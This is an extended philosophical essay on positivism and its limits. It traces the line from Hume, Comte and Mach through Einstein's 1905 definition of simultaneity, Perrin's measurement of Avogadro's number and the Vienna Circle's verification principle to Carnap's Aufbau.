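# Positivism and Its Limits: Observation, Mathematics, Other Minds and the Past

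## What positivism claims and what it calls metaphysics

Positivism is a family of philosophical views on which people know only what they observe and the logic and mathematics that organise their observations. Some positivists add that any other kind of statement is meaningless. The name comes from nineteenth-century France, and the best-known version, logical positivism, developed in Vienna in the 1920s and 1930s. Positivists of all kinds reject metaphysics, by which they mean claims about what exists, or how the world is, that neither observation nor logic and mathematics could settle. Examples are claims about whether God exists outside time and whether the world is fundamentally one thing or many.

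### The two permitted kinds of knowledge

The Scottish philosopher David Hume ended *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748) with a test for any book, such as a volume of theology or scholastic metaphysics. He asked whether it contained abstract reasoning about quantity or number, or reasoning from experience about matters of fact. If it contained neither, he wrote, "Commit it then to the flames".

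Hume had explained the two classes earlier in the book. He called it a relation of ideas that three times five equals half of thirty. Anyone can establish this by thinking, and Euclid's theorems would stay true if nature had never contained a circle or a triangle. That the sun will rise tomorrow is a matter of fact. Denying a statement shows which class it belongs to. "The cube root of 64 is half of 10" is false, since the cube root is 4, and Hume thought that nobody could even conceive it distinctly. "Caesar never existed" may be just as false, but it contains no contradiction, so only experience can prove that Caesar lived.

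Matters of fact extend beyond what a person can see at the moment. A man believes that his friend is in France because he has had a letter. Someone who finds a watch on a desert island concludes that people were once there, and someone who hears a voice in the dark concludes that somebody is present. Hume pointed out that each of them reasons from an effect to its cause. He put history, geography and astronomy on the same footing, so a history of Rome is not among the books he would burn.

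Later philosophers mostly replaced Hume's pair of terms with one from Immanuel Kant. An analytic statement is true by meaning or logic alone, while the truth of a synthetic statement depends on how the world is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analytic/Synthetic Distinction* (2003) gives two examples. Anyone who understands "All pediatricians are doctors" can see that it is true, but finding out whether all pediatricians are rich requires looking into their finances.

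The German logician Gottlob Frege made the idea more exact. "All doctors that specialize on children are doctors" is a truth of logic because it stays true whatever words replace "doctors", "specialize on" and "children", as in "All cats that chase mice are cats". "All pediatricians are doctors" is not a truth of logic, because the same kind of replacement can produce "All mice are cats". But replacing "pediatricians" with its definition turns the sentence into the first one. For Frege, a statement was analytic if definitions could turn it into a truth of logic.

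The positivists needed this because of mathematics. Mathematicians know that 7 + 5 = 12 without running experiments. Kant concluded that the statement was synthetic, because nobody finds the concept of twelve already contained in seven, five and plus, but that people could still know it independently of experience. If he was right, there is a third kind of knowledge, and a metaphysician can hope to have some. The positivists replied that mathematics is analytic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vienna Circle* (2006), they also pointed to relativity theory, which had shown that Euclid's geometry, supposedly an example of Kant's third kind of knowledge, is false of physical space. If mathematics is analytic, however, it gives no information about the world. The English positivist A. J. Ayer accepted this in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936), writing that the propositions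 of logic and mathematics "simply record our determination to use symbols in a certain fashion".

All this depends on a real line between analytic and synthetic, with every meaningful statement falling on one side or the other. The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine later doubted that there was such a line. Frege's method relies on definition and sameness of meaning, and Quine argued that nobody had explained those notions well enough. The difference between the two sentences about pediatricians is still easy to see, but Quine cast doubt on whether it can account for the whole of mathematics, as positivists need it to.

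### From Hume to Ayer

Positivism takes the word "positive" from Auguste Comte, whose lectures Harriet Martineau put into English as *The Positive Philosophy of Auguste Comte*. Comte believed that every branch of knowledge passes through three stages. In the theological stage, people explain events by the actions of gods. In the metaphysical stage, they replace the gods with abstract forces, which they take to be real things inside objects. In the positive stage, they stop asking for ultimate causes and look for laws, meaning constant relations of succession and resemblance between events. His favourite example was gravitation. Newton's law connects a huge variety of astronomical facts with the familiar weight of bodies on earth, but Comte wrote that what weight and attraction are "is not a matter of knowledge at all". He noticed that attempts to answer that question were circular, since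 people explained attraction as universal weight and weight as the earth's attraction. He also admired the physicist Joseph Fourier, who had found the laws of heat without asking what heat was.

The Austrian physicist Ernst Mach brought this attitude to physics, with the maxim that science is not concerned with claims nobody can confirm or refute. In 1922 Moritz Schlick took over Mach's old chair in Vienna, and from 1924 to 1936 the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers, mathematicians and scientists, met around him. In its 1929 manifesto, the Circle named Hume and Mach among its ancestors, as Passmore (1967) recounts in *Logical Positivism*. After a short period at the University of Vienna, Ayer presented the doctrine in English in *Language, Truth and Logic*, which he wrote at 24, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alfred Jules Ayer*. In the book's preface, he adopted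 Hume's two classes by name.

### Three different complaints about metaphysics

Ayer picked a sentence, more or less at random, from the English idealist F. H. Bradley: "the Absolute enters into, but is itself incapable of, evolution and progress". (The Absolute is the idealists' word for reality as a single whole.) Three readers might want to discard this sentence for different reasons. One thinks it is meaningless. Another thinks it may well be true but that nobody could find out. The third thinks it is meaningful, and perhaps has no view about whether anyone could know it, but holds that science does not require anyone to believe it.

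Hume's main objection to metaphysics was that we cannot know whether its claims are true. He asked whether objects outside the mind cause our perceptions, and called this "a question of fact" that experience should decide. But experience, he wrote, "must be entirely silent" here, because the mind has only its perceptions and can never compare them with the objects. On his view, then, the question makes sense and presumably has an answer. He was not perfectly consistent, since, as Passmore notes, he also accused metaphysicians of using expressions that signify nothing.

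Ayer thought the complaint about knowledge too weak for two reasons. First, a metaphysician's conclusion could be true even if it does not follow from the evidence of the senses, and the metaphysician can always claim a special power of intuition that other people lack. Second, Kant had argued that human understanding breaks down when it goes beyond possible experience, and Ayer objected that Kant could not know where that boundary runs unless he had crossed it himself. A critic who finds the fault in the sentence avoids this difficulty, because he needs no theory of what human minds can do, only a rule for telling which sentences have a meaning. The rule is the verification principle, which says that a synthetic statement has factual meaning only if some possible observation would count for or against it. Bradley's sentence and its denial both fail this test. The case against metaphysics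 then depends entirely on whether the rule is sound.

The complaint about belief is the mildest of the three, and Comte comes close to it when he tells physicists to use the law of attraction without asking what attraction is. Its best-known recent defender is Bas van Fraassen, who since 1980 has argued that a scientist can accept a theory without believing what it implies about things nobody can observe. In *small-e empiricism*, John Norton (2026) separates this sort of position into two ideas: that only experience can inform us about the world, and that experience informs us of nothing beyond its own content. He keeps the first and rejects the second, because scientists do reason from their instruments to things far removed from anyone's experience. If he is right, a thorough empiricist can still believe in electrons.

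A positivist may complain that a metaphysical sentence is meaningless, that it cannot be known, or that it should not be believed. The first complaint implies the other two, because a meaningless sentence contains nothing to know or believe. But a question can make sense even if nobody will ever learn the answer, so the other two don't imply the first. An argument that refutes the verification principle therefore leaves Hume's position largely unaffected.

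### What the word "metaphysics" covers

The word "metaphysics" is just as ambiguous, but it often means belief in hidden entities, such as Comte's abstract forces or the immortal souls and transcendent God of Ayer's preface. Ayer thought English speakers were misled by grammar into believing in one such entity, "substance", which supposedly underlies all of a thing's properties. They cannot describe a table's colour and hardness without using a noun for the table, so they suppose that the noun must name something over and above its properties. This diagnosis is plausible for substance, but it much less obviously fits atoms, which nobody could see either when the positivists began to write, and which physicists had good reasons to believe in.

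Positivists also call a dispute metaphysical when the parties agree about every observation. Ayer imagined experts trying to decide whether Goya painted a newly discovered picture. They compare it with his accepted works, look for signs of forgery and search the records of the period. They may never agree, but each of them knows what evidence would help. If the same experts turn to philosophy, the idealists maintain that the picture is a set of ideas in somebody's mind, or in God's, and the realists that it exists independently of any mind. Further examination of the picture could not help either side, and Ayer concluded that they had no factual question to argue about. He allowed that there was still a logical question about how to analyse statements that things exist. A realist will answer that Ayer has assumed the rule under dispute, that a question is factual only if observation could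 help to settle it.

The word "metaphysics" also covers the assumptions that people need before they can treat their experiences as evidence of anything. Ayer's experts make many of these even while their inquiry is still empirical. They assume that the canvas they are examining is the one somebody painted long ago, that it went on existing while nobody was looking at it, and that ink marks in an archive come from people who were there. Experience can correct particular assumptions, for instance when a record turns out to be a forgery, but whoever corrects one relies on others. Comte saw part of the problem. He wrote that theories have to rest on observed facts, yet people cannot observe facts without some theory to guide them. He supposed that early humans escaped this circle only because theology gave them a first theory that did not depend on observed facts.

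This is the awkward sense for a positivist. Science loses nothing by rejecting substance, and dropping the quarrel over whether the Goya is "ideal" may be no great loss. But an expert who gave up the belief that paintings last through time would have no evidence left about Goya. Positivists need to show either that experience supports such assumptions or that they are only conventions of language, and their opponents think neither can be shown.

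### Two test sentences

These questions are easier to handle with two ordinary sentences than with the Absolute. One is "Caesar sneezed on the morning he crossed the Rubicon." Caesar started a civil war when he led his army over that small Italian river in 49 BC. Ancient historians describe the crossing, but no surviving account mentions a sneeze.

The sentence seems plainly factual. The sneeze either happened or did not, and any soldier standing nearby could have heard it. Hume counted history as reasoning about particular facts. Ayer also wanted to protect history, and thought it would be "unplausible, to say the very least", to treat historical statements as nonsense.

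Ayer's criterion, however, refers to future experience. He wrote that a putative statement is a pseudo-proposition for a given person if, tautologies aside, its truth or falsehood is consistent with any assumption about that person's future experience. A sneeze at the Rubicon in 49 BC that left no trace is consistent with everything anyone will experience from now on, and so is its absence. Ayer did count a statement as verifiable in principle if people knew what they would have to do to check it. In 1936 this covered the claim that there were mountains on the far side of the moon, which nobody could yet check. A Soviet probe photographed the far side in 1959. But nobody can go back to listen for the sneeze, and it is unclear whether "in principle" covers that case.

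The other sentence is "The man in the next bed is in pain." A nurse who hears it will check on him and may give him morphine. She treats the sentence as true or false, and it matters a lot to him whether it is true.

The man in the next bed groans, grips the rail and, if asked, describes what he feels, so the sentence about his pain easily meets Ayer's demand that some observation be relevant to its truth. But all of this is evidence about his behaviour, and the sentence seems to be about a feeling that he has and the nurse does not. A bystander could have made the right observation of Caesar, though it is now too late, whereas nobody but the man himself could ever feel his pain. A positivist can answer that the sentence is really about the groans and the grip on the rail, but then she has to explain how a patient can keep still and hide his pain. If she concedes instead that it is about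 the feeling, she has to explain how anyone but the patient knows what it means.

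## Hume and Mach: knowledge as ordered experience

Positivism looks most convincing when a positivist asks what experience lies behind a common concept and finds less than people had assumed. Hume did this with cause and Mach did it with time. Einstein, who had read both, changed physics in 1905 by doing the same with simultaneity.

### Hume on cause

Hume called everything that comes before the mind a perception and divided perceptions into impressions and ideas. People have impressions when they sense or feel something, and ideas when they remember or imagine it. In *Of the Origin of Ideas*, he gives the example of someone who remembers the pain of excessive heat but does not feel it with anything like its original force.

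He then claimed that every simple idea copies an earlier impression, which philosophers call the copy principle. On his account, people can combine simple ideas as they like, so anyone who has seen gold and a mountain can imagine a golden mountain, but they can't invent new simple ideas. He defended the principle partly by challenging doubters to produce a simple idea with no impression behind it, and he was certain that nobody could. But he gave a counterexample himself when he admitted that someone who had seen every shade of blue except one could probably imagine the missing shade. So the principle is at most a good generalisation about minds. If nobody can find the impression behind a word, that is a reason to suspect that the word is meaningless, but it isn't proof.

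Hume, in *Of the Idea of Necessary Connexion*, applied the principle to causation. When one billiard ball strikes another, an observer sees the first ball arrive and the second move off. However closely she looks, she sees nothing that forces the second ball to move. If she did, Hume argued, she could have predicted the result of the first collision she ever saw, and nobody can do that.

Hume thought that people do not find the idea of power inside themselves when they decide to lift an arm and it goes up. They learn only from experience that the will moves the tongue and the fingers but not the heart or the liver. If they felt the power itself, they would know why it has these limits. A man whose leg has just become paralysed feels as much in command when he tries to move it as a healthy man does. The will also acts first on muscles and nerves, which most people know nothing about, and moves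 the leg only through them.

At this point Hume came close to saying that "power" and "connexion" mean nothing at all. But he then considered repeated collisions. The hundredth is just like the first, and the only change is that the observer now expects the second ball to move. Hume concluded that this feeling of expectation is the impression behind the idea of necessity. He offered two definitions of a cause. In the first, a cause is an object followed by another, where all objects similar to the first are followed by objects similar to the second. In the second, a cause is an object that is followed by another and whose appearance always makes people think of the other.

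It is hard to say what anyone loses by treating causation as nothing more than regular succession. Someone who knows that a certain vibration of a string is always followed by a certain sound can build instruments whether or not any further tie connects the two. The usual objection is that regularity is not enough, since day always follows night and nobody thinks that night causes day. Hume added, as if restating his definition, that if the first object had not existed, the second never would have. This is closer to what people mean by a cause, but it is a claim about something that did not happen, so nobody could have observed it. The difficulty matters because Hume thought all beliefs about absent things depend on cause and effect, including the belief that Caesar is dead.

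### Mach on laws, mass and time

Mach wanted the same discipline in physics. He described a law of nature as a "concise, abridged description" (quoted in Norton, *Einstein for Everyone*). A stone falls about 4.9 metres in one second, 19.6 in two and 44.1 in three. Galileo's law, that the distance grows with the square of the time, summarises these and all further measurements. Mach called this the economy of thought, because people need to remember only a formula and one number.

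Strictly speaking, though, a summary of past measurements contains nothing about stones that nobody has dropped yet. Mach's formula does cover them, and most of its value comes from this. He wrote that it reproduces "all possible motions of falling bodies", which is more than anyone has observed.

Mach's treatment of mass illustrates his method. Newton had described mass as a quantity of matter, and Mach asked what physicists measure when they measure it. Gori and Guzzardi set out his answer in *Ernst Mach*. Two bodies that act on each other accelerate in opposite directions, and the ratio of their masses is the inverse of the ratio of their accelerations. If body A accelerates at six metres per second squared and body B at two, then B has three times the mass of A. Physicists can use these ratios for everything they used quantities of matter for.

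Newton also believed in an absolute time that passes whether or not anything happens. Mach replied that when we say something changes with time, we mean only that its state depends on the state of something else, such as a pendulum or the turning earth. Nobody can compare any motion with absolute time, so he called it "an idle metaphysical conception". He treated absolute space in the same way, since people always find a body's position by reference to other bodies.

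Schlick summarised Mach as holding that a physical object is just a more or less stable pattern of colours, sounds, pressures and so on, with no hidden reality behind it. Gori and Guzzardi warn that recent scholars find this picture too simple, but it is the one the positivists inherited.

### Einstein's definition of simultaneity

Einstein had spent about seven years on a conflict between two principles. One was that the laws of physics are the same for everybody who moves steadily. The other was that light in empty space always travels at the same speed, however its source moves. The two seemed incompatible, because somebody who chases a beam of light should find that it moves away from him more slowly.

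In *On the Electrodynamics of Moving Bodies*, Einstein (1905) began by asking what people mean when they give the time of an event. "The train arrives at seven" means that the train arrives at the same time as a watch's small hand points to seven. This works if the watch is at the station. But nobody experiences two events together if they are far apart, so Einstein thought it necessary to define "simultaneous" for such events.

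He imagined identical clocks at two places, A and B. A flash of light leaves A when the clock there reads t<sub>A</sub>, reflects off a mirror at B when the clock there reads t<sub>B</sub>, and returns to A at t′<sub>A</sub>. The clocks are synchronised if

t<sub>B</sub> − t<sub>A</sub> = t′<sub>A</sub> − t<sub>B</sub>

If the flash leaves at noon and returns two microseconds later, for instance, the clock at B should have read one microsecond past noon when the flash arrived. This is a definition because checking that light takes equally long in each direction would require clocks at both ends that already agreed.

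Suppose that a train passes a platform at 180 metres per microsecond, which is 60 per cent of the speed of light, and that it is 480 metres long as people on the platform measure it. Clocks at its rear and front both show platform time. A flash leaves the rear at time 0. The front is moving away from the flash, so the flash gains on it at only 300 − 180 = 120 metres per microsecond and takes four microseconds to reach it. On the way back, the rear moves towards the flash, so the gap closes at 300 + 180 = 480 metres per microsecond and the trip takes one microsecond. The flash is therefore back at the rear at time 5.

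The passengers use the same definition. They can treat the train as stationary, and light has the same speed for them in both directions, so by their reckoning the flash reached the front halfway through its round trip, when the rear clock showed 2.5 microseconds. But the front clock showed 4 at that moment. The passengers conclude that the clocks are out by 1.5 microseconds, while the people on the platform say the clocks agree. Neither side has made a mistake. Whether two distant events are simultaneous depends on who is moving, so Einstein could keep both his principles. For a real train 300 metres long, moving at 100 metres per second, the disagreement is about a third of a trillionth of a second, too small for anyone to have noticed.

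This is an excellent result for positivism, because physicists had assumed for centuries, without any basis in experience, that simultaneity is the same for everyone. Einstein said in 1915 that reading Mach, and Hume even more, had greatly influenced him. Neither had discussed distant simultaneity, and Norton's *How Hume and Mach Helped Einstein Find Special Relativity* (2004) argues that Einstein took from them the general view that a concept is fictional wherever it goes beyond experience. According to a post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2019), John Stachel instead thinks that Einstein learned from Hume to see space and time as relations. The Einstein Papers' *Electrodynamics of Moving Bodies* also points out that Henri Poincaré had written in 1898 that we have no direct intuition of the simultaneity of distant events.

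The German philosopher Hans Reichenbach went further and claimed that physicists had to adopt the verifiability theory of meaning to make sense of the experiments. His evidence was a comparison with the Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz, whose theory made the same predictions as Einstein's but included an ether, a medium for light, with a state of rest that nobody could ever detect. Reichenbach was right that something is wrong with such an ether, but Norton replies that we understand what Lorentz believed and just have no good reason to believe it. I find nothing in the 1905 argument that needs more than this. The definition was also not enough on its own, since the train example depends on the claim that light has the same speed for everybody, which is a claim about the world that could have been false.

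### Atoms

Mach applied the same standard to atoms, and it led him to the wrong conclusion. The biographical entry *Mach, Ernst* notes that his 1863 physics textbook for medical students accepted atoms, at least as a working hypothesis. By the early 1870s he had turned against them. He complained that physicists gave invisible things the properties of visible ones, and he thought atoms superfluous as long as physicists could describe the phenomena without them. In *Space and Geometry* (1906) he wrote that the "very nature" of atoms and molecules made it impossible ever to perceive them with the senses.

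The complaint was reasonable at the time. Chemists knew the relative weights of atoms but not their absolute weights, and Perrin (1926) conceded in his Nobel lecture, *Discontinuous Structure of Matter*, that the laws of chemistry would stay the same if every atom became a thousand times smaller. To find the absolute weights, physicists needed Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard quantity of any substance, such as 32 grams of oxygen. Estimates from the theory of gases ranged from 4 × 10²³ to 12 × 10²³ and relied on doubtful simplifications.

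The French physicist Jean Perrin found a way to measure the mass of a molecule using a microscope. Air gets thinner with height, and the heavier the molecules of a gas, the faster it thins out. Tiny grains suspended in water jiggle constantly, a movement called Brownian motion, and Perrin reasoned that they should behave like a gas of enormous molecules. He spent months spinning a kilogram of gamboge, a yellow resin, in a centrifuge to get a few decigrams of grains of equal size, about 0.75 micrometres across. Then he counted the grains at different heights in a drop of liquid.

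Oxygen thins to half its density with every five kilometres of height. Perrin's grains did so every six thousandths of a millimetre, a distance about 800 million times shorter, so a grain must weigh about 800 million times as much as an oxygen molecule. Allowing for the buoyancy of the water, a grain weighs roughly 4.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ grams, so an oxygen molecule weighs about 5.3 × 10⁻²³ grams, and 32 grams of oxygen contain about 6 × 10²³ molecules. Perrin's careful measurement gave 6.8 × 10²³.

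One such number would not have settled much. But Perrin and others also got it in quite different ways:

| What the experimenters measured | Avogadro's number (× 10²³) |
|---|---|
| Thinning of dilute grains with height | 6.8 |
| Compression of concentrated grains | 6.2 |
| Chance fluctuations in the density of grains | 6.0 |
| How far grains wander | 6.4 |
| How fast grains rotate | 6.5 |
| Blueness of the sky | 6.5 |
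| Radiation from hot bodies | 6.4 |
| Electric charge on microscopic particles | 6.1 |
| Helium atoms from radioactive decay, counted one by one | 6.2 to 7.0 |

The five results from grains are less independent than they look, because they all depend on treating grains as if they were molecules, an assumption the other results do not share. If molecules exist, the agreement is what we would expect. It is an extraordinary coincidence if they are only an aid to calculation, since the colour of the sky and the tumbling of resin spheres give the same value for Avogadro's number. A determined follower of Mach could answer that the agreement is one more regularity among observations, which a formula containing Avogadro's number summarises economically. This answer is consistent, but it is hard to see why anyone would have looked for a link between the sky and the resin without taking molecules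 seriously.

Perrin had little patience with scientists who refused to ask about what they could not see, since "what is inaccessible today" may become accessible tomorrow. Mach had conflated being invisible with being untestable. Lorentz's theory made its state of rest impossible to detect, whereas atoms were only too small to see. Perrin's results therefore count heavily against the idea, which Norton rejects, that experience informs us of nothing beyond its own content, but not against the rest of empiricism.

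Mach remained unconvinced that atoms exist. According to the Linda Hall Library, Einstein met him around 1909 and left thinking he had changed Mach's mind, but Mach's private letters show otherwise. The chemist Bohuslav Brauner (1924) recalled in *Einstein and Mach* that when he asked Mach at the start of the First World War whether radioactivity proved that atoms exist, Mach told him not to make himself "a proselyte on atomism".

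### Einstein's break with Mach

Einstein was involved in both stories, because he also worked out the theory of Brownian motion that Perrin tested. At first he still considered himself an admirer of Mach. *Mach, Einstein, and the Search for Reality* (Holton, 1968) quotes a 1909 letter in which Einstein told Mach of his strong influence on the younger physicists. That same year Mach publicly accepted the principle of relativity. In 1921, five years after Mach's death, Einstein's readers learned that Mach had attacked the theory.

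By then Einstein had already cooled towards Mach. In 1917 he wrote to his friend Michele Besso that Mach's approach "cannot give birth to anything living" and could only exterminate vermin. In 1922 he said Mach had produced a catalogue, not a system. Norton uses Newton's spinning bucket to show how differently Einstein and Mach worked. Newton had noticed that the water in the bucket curves upwards at the edges once the water itself is turning. Mach said nobody was competent to say what would happen if the sides of the bucket were several leagues thick. Einstein guessed that such a massive bucket would drag the water round with it. This guess guided his work on general relativity for years, though he later gave it up.

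In 1948 Einstein explained his disagreement with Mach to Besso. He said Mach thought that scientists discover theories by ordering experience, and overlooked the part that they freely invent. Einstein had done some of this inventing himself in 1905, when he chose a definition of simultaneity that experience had not forced on him. He also told Besso that Mach, to be consistent, would have had to reject physical reality as well as atoms.

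### The porter and the letter

Hume had faced that consequence two centuries earlier, in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). In the section *Of scepticism with regard to the senses*, he describes himself sitting in his room with his face to the fire. He hears a noise like a door turning on its hinges, and a little later a porter brings him a letter from a friend who says he is two hundred leagues away.

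Hume cannot make sense of the noise, the porter or the letter from what he perceives. He has only known that noise to come from a moving door, so the door must still exist although he isn't looking at it. Human bodies are heavy and do not float up to an upper room, so the stairs he remembers must still be there. To explain his friend's letter, he has to suppose "the whole sea and continent between us", along with the posts and ferries that carried it. Otherwise, the noise, the porter and the letter would all contradict his past experience.

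When Hume hears a door he cannot see, he supposes that it was there all along. This looks like ordinary reasoning from effects to causes, and he at first describes it that way. But such reasoning is a habit, and a habit comes from regularities that somebody has perceived. The regularity Hume has perceived is incomplete, because he often hears a door without seeing one, and can break the connection just by turning his head. In supposing that the door was there all along, he credits the world with more regularity than he has ever found in it, which no habit could have taught him to do. He suggests that the imagination continues beyond what he has perceived, as a galley glides on after the rowers have stopped, but he doubts that this tendency is enough to support "so vast an edifice" as the belief in all external objects.

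So Hume adds another cause of the belief in lasting objects. When he shuts his eyes and opens them again, the furniture looks just as it did. The new perceptions resemble the old ones so closely that he takes them for the same, and to hide the gap between them he imagines something that lasted throughout, which he calls a fiction. Philosophers try to improve on this by saying that perceptions come and go while the objects that cause them remain, but Hume objects, as he does elsewhere, that nobody can compare perceptions with objects.

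The belief in the stairs is thus neither a truth about the relations of ideas nor a conclusion that experience supports, yet Hume cannot reason about the porter without it. Opponents of positivism call such suppositions metaphysics. Hume kept the belief and did not call it meaningless. He had opened the section by declaring it vain to ask whether bodies exist, because everyone must assume in all their reasoning that they do. By the end he was inclined to put no faith in his senses at all, and he thought that no argument could cure the doubt. He wrote that only "carelessness and in-attention" could help, and he expected his reader to believe in the external world again within an hour.

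## Logical positivism: meaning tied to verification

Hume kept believing in the stairs because he could not help it. The members of the Vienna Circle hoped for a better basis than habit. They thought modern logic, which Hume did not have, could show how to build statements about stairs and porters out of statements about experience. They called a statement meaningless if nobody could connect it with experience at all. Logic also seemed to solve an old problem they had with mathematics.

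### Mathematics without experience

Mathematics was a problem for empiricists because observation only tells people what has happened so far. Hans Hahn, a mathematician in the Vienna Circle, described this in *Logic, Mathematics and Knowledge of Nature* (1933). Heated bodies have always expanded, but the next one might not, whereas two and two will certainly make four next time. Earlier empiricists such as John Stuart Mill had argued that arithmetic is also a generalisation from experience. Hahn rejected this using Hume's test of whether the opposite can be imagined. He could imagine a heated body that fails to expand, but not twice two making five.

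Hahn's own answer was that mathematics records how people have agreed to talk. Someone who decides to call a certain plant both "snow rose" and "helleborus niger" can be sure that every snow rose is a helleborus niger, but learns nothing about when it flowers or where it grows. Hahn would test a man's claim that he had heated some iron to 800 degrees and it had not turned red. But if the man said that the iron had turned both red and not red, Hahn would stop talking to him, as he would stop playing chess with someone who moved the bishop like a rook. Likewise, "2 + 3" means the same as "5", and "24 × 31" means the same as "744", although most people have to calculate before they see it. Hahn thought that an omniscient being would have no use for logic or arithmetic.

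Frege and his successors gave this idea some substance by showing how to express numbers in purely logical terms. For example, "There are two cats in the room" can be restated without number words as "There is a cat in the room, and another cat, and no others." From 1910 onwards, Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead extended the method to much of mathematics, but they had to assume that there are infinitely many objects, which hardly looks like a convention about words.

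A worse difficulty came from inside the Circle in 1930, when Kurt Gödel announced that any consistent system of axioms and rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some arithmetical truth unprovable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carnap replied that arithmetic needs an endless series of ever richer languages, and that a statement can be analytic even if proving it would take infinitely many steps. This keeps mathematics analytic, but unlike in the snow rose example, someone who knows the conventions can't always see what follows from them.

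### Carnap's criterion and Wittgenstein's formula

If mathematics is analytic, only statements about the world need a connection with experience. Rudolf Carnap, a German philosopher who joined the Circle in 1926, described that connection in *The Meaning Criterion*, part of his *Pseudoproblems in Philosophy* (1928). In his account, an experience supports a statement if the statement reports it, or if someone can infer the statement, deductively or inductively, from that experience and earlier ones. A statement has factual content if people can at least conceive of and describe an experience that would support it or its denial.

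The condition is easy to meet. "There is a three-legged table in the next room" meets it because anyone can go and look. "There is a certain red colour whose sight causes terror" also meets it, although nobody knows how to find the colour, because people can describe seeing red and being terrified by it. But Carnap ruled out the claim that Jupiter is sitting in a particular cloud if the speaker adds that nothing people perceive, including the cloud's appearance, could reveal him.

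To justify this, he listed a series of expressions: the sentence about Jupiter, "This rock is sad", "This triangle is virtuous", "Berlin horse blue", and finally "bu ba bi". He thought that anyone who accepted the first as meaningful would have no good reason to reject the rest. But a sentence about a god in a cloud, which people can picture, is obviously different from a string of words with no grammar. The Circle had a better argument. When critics protested that metaphysical sentences did mean something, its members asked what that meaning was, if it was neither empirical nor emotional, and they seldom got a convincing answer.

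Another version came from the Austrian philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who did not belong to the Circle but met some of its members. On 22 December 1929 he told Schlick and Schlick's student Friedrich Waismann that the sense of a proposition is its verification. Waismann published the idea in 1930, writing that the meaning of a sentence "is the method of its verification", as Norton's *Logical Positivism and Logical Empiricism* (2022) recounts. Members of the Circle often traced the idea to Wittgenstein's earlier book, the *Tractatus*. They seem to have been mistaken, since the *Tractatus* explains meaning by what would make a sentence true and does not discuss how anyone would find out whether it is.

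Uebel (2019), in *Verificationism and (Some of) its Discontents*, argues that Carnap offered a criterion of significance, which sorts meaningful statements from meaningless ones, while Wittgenstein offered a theory of meaning, which says what a statement means. In the example of the nurse and the man in the next bed, "He is in pain" passes Carnap's test if the man's groans would count in its favour. On Wittgenstein's formula, the sentence means whatever the nurse would do to check it, so the groans become part of its meaning. Anyone who accepts the theory must also accept the criterion, but one can accept the criterion without the theory. The objection that people must understand a sentence before they can know how to check it is therefore mainly a problem for the theory.

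Schlick and Waismann adopted Wittgenstein's theory, and Schlick still held it in 1936, the year he died. Carnap seems to have accepted it around 1930. From 1935 he wanted only a criterion, because the Polish logician Alfred Tarski had led him to distinguish a statement's truth from its verification. Hahn and Otto Neurath, a social scientist, mostly sided with Carnap. Reichenbach, in Berlin, had his own theory of meaning, based on probabilities. Ayer's book gave a criterion but left the theory behind it vague. Wittgenstein soon gave up the theory, and Hymers argues in *Going around the Vienna Circle* (2005) that he had never meant to reduce everything to experience.

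### Why laws of nature forced a change

Wittgenstein also required that verification be complete. If nobody could completely verify a proposition, he said, "I cannot have meant anything with the proposition either." Laws of nature cannot meet this requirement. Galileo's law covers stones that nobody has dropped yet, so no physicist can finish checking it.

Wittgenstein and Schlick accepted that nobody can finish checking a law, and they denied that laws are statements. On their view, Galileo's law is an instruction for making statements. A physicist follows it by writing "This stone will have fallen 19.6 metres after two seconds", which she can check. The idea fits Mach's view that laws are tools for saving thought. But physicists call a law false when its predictions fail, and an instruction can be bad but not false. Statements about ordinary objects can't be fully checked either, because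 "There is a table in the next room" implies endlessly many things about what people would see and feel if they went in.

From about 1931 Carnap, Hahn, Neurath and the physicist Philipp Frank rejected this view. Hahn argued in 1932 lectures that laws are meaningful, and Carnap counted a law as meaningful if observable consequences followed from it. By the mid-1930s Carnap required only that some observation could partly confirm or disconfirm a statement.

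Carnap also gave up the demand that scientists define all their words by observations. Defining "soluble" as "dissolves if put in water", for example, fails because in modern logic an "if" statement counts as true whenever its first half is false. A match that burned to ash yesterday without ever getting wet would therefore be soluble. He proposed instead that if a thing is put in water, it is soluble if and only if it dissolves. This partial definition settles whether the word applies to things put in water and leaves it open for everything else.

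Carnap called the whole development the liberalisation of empiricism. In *Testability and Meaning* (1936–37) he stopped asserting that all knowledge comes from experience and presented empiricism as a proposal instead: "we require the language of science to be restricted in a certain way". The weaker rule suits science much better than Wittgenstein's did, but it is harder to state precisely without readmitting metaphysics. Carnap and Schlick also disagreed about whether a possible verification had to be compatible with the laws of nature or only free of contradiction.

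### The *Aufbau*

Phenomenalists think that statements about things are really statements about actual and possible experiences. Mill had called matter "a Permanent Possibility of Sensation", a phrase Godfrey-Smith quotes in *Logic Plus Empiricism* to show how odd phenomenalism is. In *Der logische Aufbau der Welt* (1928), or *The Logical Structure of the World*, usually called the *Aufbau*, Carnap tried to translate statements about things into statements about experiences. He wanted to define every concept of science, step by step, from a single undefined relation between one person's experiences.

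Carnap began with the person's own mind. He started from everything a person experiences at one moment, rather than from separate sensations such as a patch of colour, as Mach had, because Gestalt psychologists had convinced him that people experience wholes before they pick out parts. His one basic relation holds when the person remembers an earlier moment as similar in some respect to a later one. To define a quality such as blue, he collected the largest groups of moments in which every member resembles every other, and treated each group as the quality its members share. From such groups he defined particular shades, and then the different senses. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, he identified sight as the sense with five dimensions, two for the position of a colour in the visual field and three for its hue, saturation and brightness.

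The American philosopher Nelson Goodman found flaws in this method. Suppose someone has only three experiences, one containing red and blue, one blue and green, and one green and red. Each resembles the other two, so Carnap's method puts all three in one group, but no colour appears in all three.

The next level consists of physical things. Carnap projected the colours a person sees along lines of sight onto points in space and time. Many projections fit the same experiences, so he added rules for choosing between them. Colours should change as slowly as possible and move as little as possible, and the person may fill in the colours of points he is not looking at. A visible thing is a cluster of neighbouring points whose colours stay fairly stable. The person's own body is the visible thing that is always close to his point of view, and when something touches it he has sensations of touch.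 Carnap then replaced the colours with numbers to get from this world to that of physics.

These rules fill in what we don't perceive, a task Hume had left to the imagination. Under them, his stairs keep their colours while he sits by the fire, because a world in which the stairs vanished and came back would change more than necessary.

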